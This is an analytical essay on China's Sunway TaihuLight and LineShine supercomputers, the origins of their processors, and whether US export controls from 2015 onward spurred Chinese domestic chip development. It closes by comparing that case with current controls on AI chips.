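Fu and colleagues described a more typical case, the Community Atmosphere Model, a widely used climate program with about half a million lines of code. They adapted it mainly with automatic translation tools. A core group's peak speed is 33 times as high with its computing cores as with its management core alone. Using the computing cores made some calculation-heavy parts of the program run up to 22 times as fast, but the whole program ran only about twice as fast.

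### Who manufactured the chip

The evidence that Chinese engineers designed the SW26010 is strong, because they published the design in detail over several years. Much less is known about its manufacture. In June 2016 TOP500 described the processors as "exclusively designed and built in China", while Feldman reported that the manufacturing process was still undisclosed. That December, NSA-DOE reported a 28-nanometer process and also placed production in China. The designers confirmed the process in 2021, and the abstract of *Shenwei-26010* gives the chip's area as more than 500 square millimeters, a size that is hard to make without defects.

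None of these accounts identifies the factory or discusses its equipment. Feldman named the Shanghai design center as the manufacturer, but this is probably a mix-up, since TechCentral.ie and NSA-DOE both credit the center only with developing ShenWei chips. Chinese chip factories at the time relied heavily on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so even a chip made entirely in China would almost certainly have depended on imported machines.

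The development work also used foreign parts. The prototype's 374 programmable chips came from two American companies, Altera and Xilinx. The origin of the interconnect is less clear. The Wuxi center called it a custom development, but Dongarra told The Next Platform that it looked like InfiniBand, a networking standard that BlueLight had also used, and that it could have come from the foreign supplier Mellanox. The 2015 listing did not restrict such purchases by the Sunway team. Several of the chip's designers later published under the name of the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, as in *面向智能计算的国产众核处理器架构研究* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), and the Commerce Department did not add that institute to the Entity List until 2019.

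## The episode as evidence that export controls spur domestic chips

The Sunway team had designed the forerunner of TaihuLight's processor before the US restriction, and the 2015 listing did not apply to the team at all. Commentators still treat the sequence of events as support for a general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In 2015 the United States cut China off from the processors it needed for the fastest supercomputers.
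2. China then took first place in the world with its own processors.
3. Without the cutoff, it would not have done so, or not so soon.
4. Export controls of this kind therefore defeat themselves.

China did take first place with its own processors sixteen months after the listing. But the United States had cut off only four institutions, and TaihuLight's design dates suggest that China didn't need the cutoff. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because a control that hastens a rival chip can still be worthwhile for the country that imposes it if it delays the targeted work long enough.

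Saying that the listing "spurred" domestic chips can mean that it started the Chinese effort, sped it up, or moved buyers from American to Chinese chips. Whether the listing failed to deny China computing power is a separate question, because a control can fail in that way without spurring domestic chips.

### Starting the domestic effort and speeding it up

China's effort to develop domestic chips began before the 2015 listing. The Sunway team had built BlueLight with its own processors in 2011. The Chinese government also issued a plan for its semiconductor industry in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

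A defender of the argument could reply that earlier foreign restrictions prompted China's domestic effort. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) says that in the 1980s imported high-performance computers had to stand in glass rooms, where foreign staff held the keys and checked all the data. The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, calls this a lasting motive for building China's own supercomputers. The story shows how people in the sector explain their work, but not what the government would have done without the glass rooms. Participants in the NSA-DOE meeting who had dealt with Chinese supercomputing centers reported meeting people with a different motive, who saw computing mainly as a way to reduce poverty, help companies build better products and move the economy from "Made in China" to "Made by China".

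The Matrix-2000 is the one good example supporting the claim that the listing sped up Chinese chip development. NUDT had planned to buy Intel's accelerator and would probably not have put more than 35,000 of its own chips into Tianhe-2A if Intel had been free to sell. In June 2016 Feldman wrote that the embargo had led to "a more concerted effort" to develop and manufacture such chips in China. He offered no evidence for this, though NUDT had announced the Matrix-2000 a year earlier.

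Feldman did not count TaihuLight as part of that effort, and the evidence supports, at most, a launch six months early. He also thought Intel's new chips would have brought Tianhe-2 to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight, but Intel's own delays make that unlikely.

### Moving buyers to Chinese chips

Government funding for a domestic product does not guarantee that anyone will use it. According to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Chinese makers of chipmaking machines had only about 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the United States and its allies tightened controls. State support from 2014 onward did little to raise that share through 2021, because few customers wanted the machines. The share then rose from 25 percent in 2024 to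 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent.

This is a good answer to the objection that China's drive for self-sufficiency came before the controls. Even a drive that began decades earlier can depend on the controls for customers, whose orders pay for the next version of the product and whose complaints help improve it. But the market shares alone do not prove that the controls caused the change, since Beijing can also press factories to buy domestic products.

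The 2015 listing led very few supercomputing buyers to switch to Chinese chips. The Guangzhou center replaced its Intel accelerators with Chinese ones because of it, but the supplier was NUDT, which had built the machine. Three years later, no other system in the TOP500 used the chip. The Sunway team and its host centers had already chosen Chinese processors before the listing, and Sugon's commercial business continued to use American ones.

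### Denying computing power

The Commerce Department justified the 2015 listing by citing nuclear weapons work, so the fairest test of the restriction is whether it left the four institutions with less computing power. It did for a time, because the Tianhe-2 upgrade came roughly one to two years later than it probably would have with Intel's chips.

NUDT also got around the restriction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) reports that the university had kept buying goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, and at four addresses not on the list. The rule does not describe the goods, which could have included some of the additional Xeons in Tianhe-2A, although no public source connects the two.

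The listing denied China as a whole very little, because TaihuLight soon gave it a much faster machine than Tianhe-2, at a center that was not listed. It is not publicly known whether Chinese weapons designers ever used TaihuLight, but NSA-DOE considered the programs that Chinese researchers were running for nuclear reactors and jet engines "good proxies" for the tools needed to design weapons.

NSA-DOE also concluded that export controls on supercomputer components "do little to retard the development of foreign competition" and make American technology less competitive. The claim that controls are ineffective does not imply that they helped China. The passage is about such controls in general and does not mention the 2015 listing. It comes from a discussion of partnerships with industry, and the participants included American suppliers, who had a commercial interest in looser rules.

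The participants' policy advice was correspondingly modest. They wanted the government to modernize the export control process to account for "the new reality of Chinese technological capability and business practices", not to abolish it. They also suggested that the United States stop applying its arms-export rules to supercomputing innovations developed with government support.

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

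The US government instead extended the Entity List to the organizations behind TaihuLight. In June 2019 it added Sugon, three chip companies linked to Sugon, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, where several of the SW26010's designers later worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security named Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the three leaders of China's work on exaflop machines. It also said that a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff owned the Jiangnan institute.

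In April 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven more organizations to its Entity List (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2021). They were the Wuxi center that housed TaihuLight, the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, the Shanghai design center that had developed TaihuLight's chip, and the chip companies Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium. The list now included all six national centers that had existed in 2014. License applications for the new entries faced a presumption of denial, a stricter policy than the case-by-case review that the bureau had promised in 2015.

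These dates make it harder to infer cause and effect from the sequence of controls and machines. The Wuxi center ranked first in the TOP500 in 2016 and was added to the Entity List five years later. At a conference in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries in the TOP500 with Chinese institutions on the Entity List. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, summarized the slide's message as being that the United States had turned the ranking into a "hitlist". If success led to sanctions, controls and Chinese-designed machines would appear together whether or not the controls affected chip design.

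### LineShine

LineShine, a machine at the national center in Shenzhen, is a better example for the argument than TaihuLight. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2026 and kept it in November (TOP500, 2026). Lu Yutong, who had helped design Tianhe-2 and announced the Matrix-2000, led the development team (Sun Yat-sen University, *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, 2026). Work on the hardware began in 2023 (Dongarra, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, 2026), two years after the Shenzhen center was added to the Entity List.

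LineShine has 22,680 nodes with two LX2 processors each, only 11 percent more chips than TaihuLight. Each LX2 has 304 cores, and each core can perform 128 operations per cycle at 1.55 billion cycles per second. This gives the chip a peak of 60.3 teraflops, about 20 times that of TaihuLight's chip. The LX2 has built-in units for matrix arithmetic, which most large machines perform on separate accelerators.

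The table compares LineShine with TaihuLight and El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. Most of the figures come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and Dongarra's report.

| | TaihuLight | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 0.093 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
| Linpack as share of peak | 74% | 80% | 66% |
| HPCG | 0.37 petaflops | 22.0 petaflops | 17.4 petaflops |
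| HPCG as share of peak | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Energy efficiency on Linpack (gigaflops per watt) | 6.05 | 52.1 | 60.9 |

LineShine avoids TaihuLight's major weakness, slow memory. Its LX2 has fast memory in the same package as the processor, and the machine leads both the HPCG and TOP500 rankings.

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) uses LineShine to argue that export controls are self-defeating. The commentary cites the 2015 restriction on four facilities linked to Tianhe-2, says that Washington later expanded the blacklist, and concludes that sanctions became "a catalyst for innovation". Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in this conclusion, but Lockwood reached a similar one, writing that the blacklisting of Chinese centers appeared to have succeeded in forcing China to develop its own supercomputer supply chain.

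The history of Lu's machines fits this account. Tianhe-2 relied on American chips for all its computing power, Tianhe-2A relied on them for only a small part, and LineShine needs no American processors. It is less clear how much of this the 2015 listing caused. When Lu spoke in July 2015, after the listing, she already expected the next Tianhe system to have a domestic host processor. By 2023, the listing of the Shenzhen center and country-wide limits on advanced chips had also taken effect. LineShine is therefore evidence about a decade of accumulated controls, and there is no comparable Chinese team with free access to American chips to show what would have happened without them.

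The origin of the LX2 matters even more, but Dongarra's report gives neither the manufacturer nor the manufacturing process. TechSpot reports that Huawei is thought to have designed the chip. Lockwood found a Huawei mathematics library among the machine's software, which is consistent with this but only weak evidence for it. The processor uses an instruction set from the British company Arm. Lockwood inferred from the fast memory's size and speed that it could be Chinese, but he also pointed out that foreign factories may have made or assembled parts of the chip.

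LineShine supports the claim that China can now build a leading supercomputer under sanctions if a Chinese factory made the LX2, but it is mainly evidence of a gap in the controls if a foreign factory did. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation drew a policy lesson opposite to Xinhua's. Techstrong.it reported that he wants Washington to tighten its limits on selling general-purpose processors to China and on making them for Chinese customers.

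### Nine years away from first place

No Chinese machine led the TOP500 between TaihuLight in 2017 and LineShine in 2026. This gap does not prove that the export controls worked, because the ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, and China had stopped submitting its best ones.

Sources disagree about when Chinese systems disappeared from the ranking. Lockwood dates the absence from 2016, while according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), China stopped submitting systems in 2023. Most likely, the leading machines disappeared first and smaller ones later, although 2016 is slightly too early even for the leading machines, since the upgraded Tianhe-2A entered the ranking in 2018.

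The TOP500 list still omits at least one large Chinese machine. According to Lockwood, a technical paper on LineShine describes a different Chinese exaflop system in some detail, yet TOP500 reported no other big Chinese system in November 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the official count as 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, but the omission makes that count a poor guide to the balance of computing power. Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was surprised by China's decision to submit LineShine, but not by its rank.

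The silence may be a result of US policy. *American Affairs* (2024) says the 2015 controls forced Chinese supercomputing to stop revealing new systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead links the secrecy to the US actions of 2019 and 2021, which followed Chinese announcements. The later dates fit better, because the Sunway team published TaihuLight's design in detail in 2016 and NUDT presented Tianhe-2A at a conference in 2017. Either way, the controls probably left the United States knowing less about Chinese machines.

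American companies also keep their largest machines off the list. Goodrich told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies submitted their machines. Those companies built their systems for AI, which mostly uses less precise arithmetic than Linpack's 64-bit calculations. On a benchmark that permits lower precision, LineShine came fourth with 7.9 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7.

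### How far the case carries over to AI chips

The same argument is now common in debates about AI chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that withholding American chips will push China to develop its own more effectively. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that this concern grew after China produced a 7-nanometer chip for Huawei phones. Some differences between the AI chip controls and the 2015 listing strengthen the argument, and others weaken it.

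| | 2015 listing | AI chip controls since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | four named institutions | China as a whole |
| Goods | any US-regulated product | chips above set performance thresholds, and chipmaking equipment |
| Chips needed | about 27,000 to 35,000 for the Tianhe-2 upgrade | possibly millions for a single AI model by 2030 |

The backfire argument is stronger now than it was in 2015 because the controls affect more buyers. When the United States restricts a whole country, every Chinese company that wants advanced AI chips becomes a possible customer for domestic ones. Washington has since weakened this effect. In December 2025 it relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, and it now licenses sales to China case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. If Chinese companies with access to the H200 return to Nvidia, that would suggest they had bought from Huawei more because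 of the controls than because of Beijing's policy or the quality of Huawei's products.

The restrictions on equipment count against the backfire argument. In 2015 the United States withheld finished processors from four institutions but did not stop Chinese factories from buying the foreign machines they needed to make substitutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls of October 2022 and October 2023 also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the most advanced lithography systems, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese chip companies therefore gained customers but lost access to some of the machines they need to serve them.

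Manufacturing problems also matter much more for AI. A large chip is more likely than a small one to contain a defect, so a factory that makes good phone chips may still produce few working AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* found that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made a production-quality phone processor on its newest process, but judged that yields were too low to use it for data center AI chips. Throwing away most of a factory's output is feasible for a state that wants one supercomputer, but not for a company that has to supply a whole industry.

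Demand for AI chips is also far larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says OpenAI trained its leading 2023 model on about 25,000 graphics processors, fewer chips than TaihuLight contains, and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could use up to millions by 2030.

Analysts differ less in their estimates of Chinese output than in the conclusions they draw from them. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) predicts that China's several hundred older lithography machines can print millions of high-end dies (the silicon pieces inside chips) in 2026, and that Huawei will package them into AI accelerators. It warns that this could be enough to contest American leadership in AI. It also calls for country-wide limits on lithography machines, because the existing rules, much like the 2015 listing, target particular companies and so still leave gaps.

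*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), deliberately assumes very high Huawei production, at 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. These figures are of the same order as AEI's, although an accelerator can contain more than one die. After accounting for chip quality, CFR puts Huawei's total computing power output at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia's output grows faster. TaihuLight took first place with about 41,000 working chips, but on CFR's figures even 2 million Huawei chips a year would leave China far behind in AI computing.
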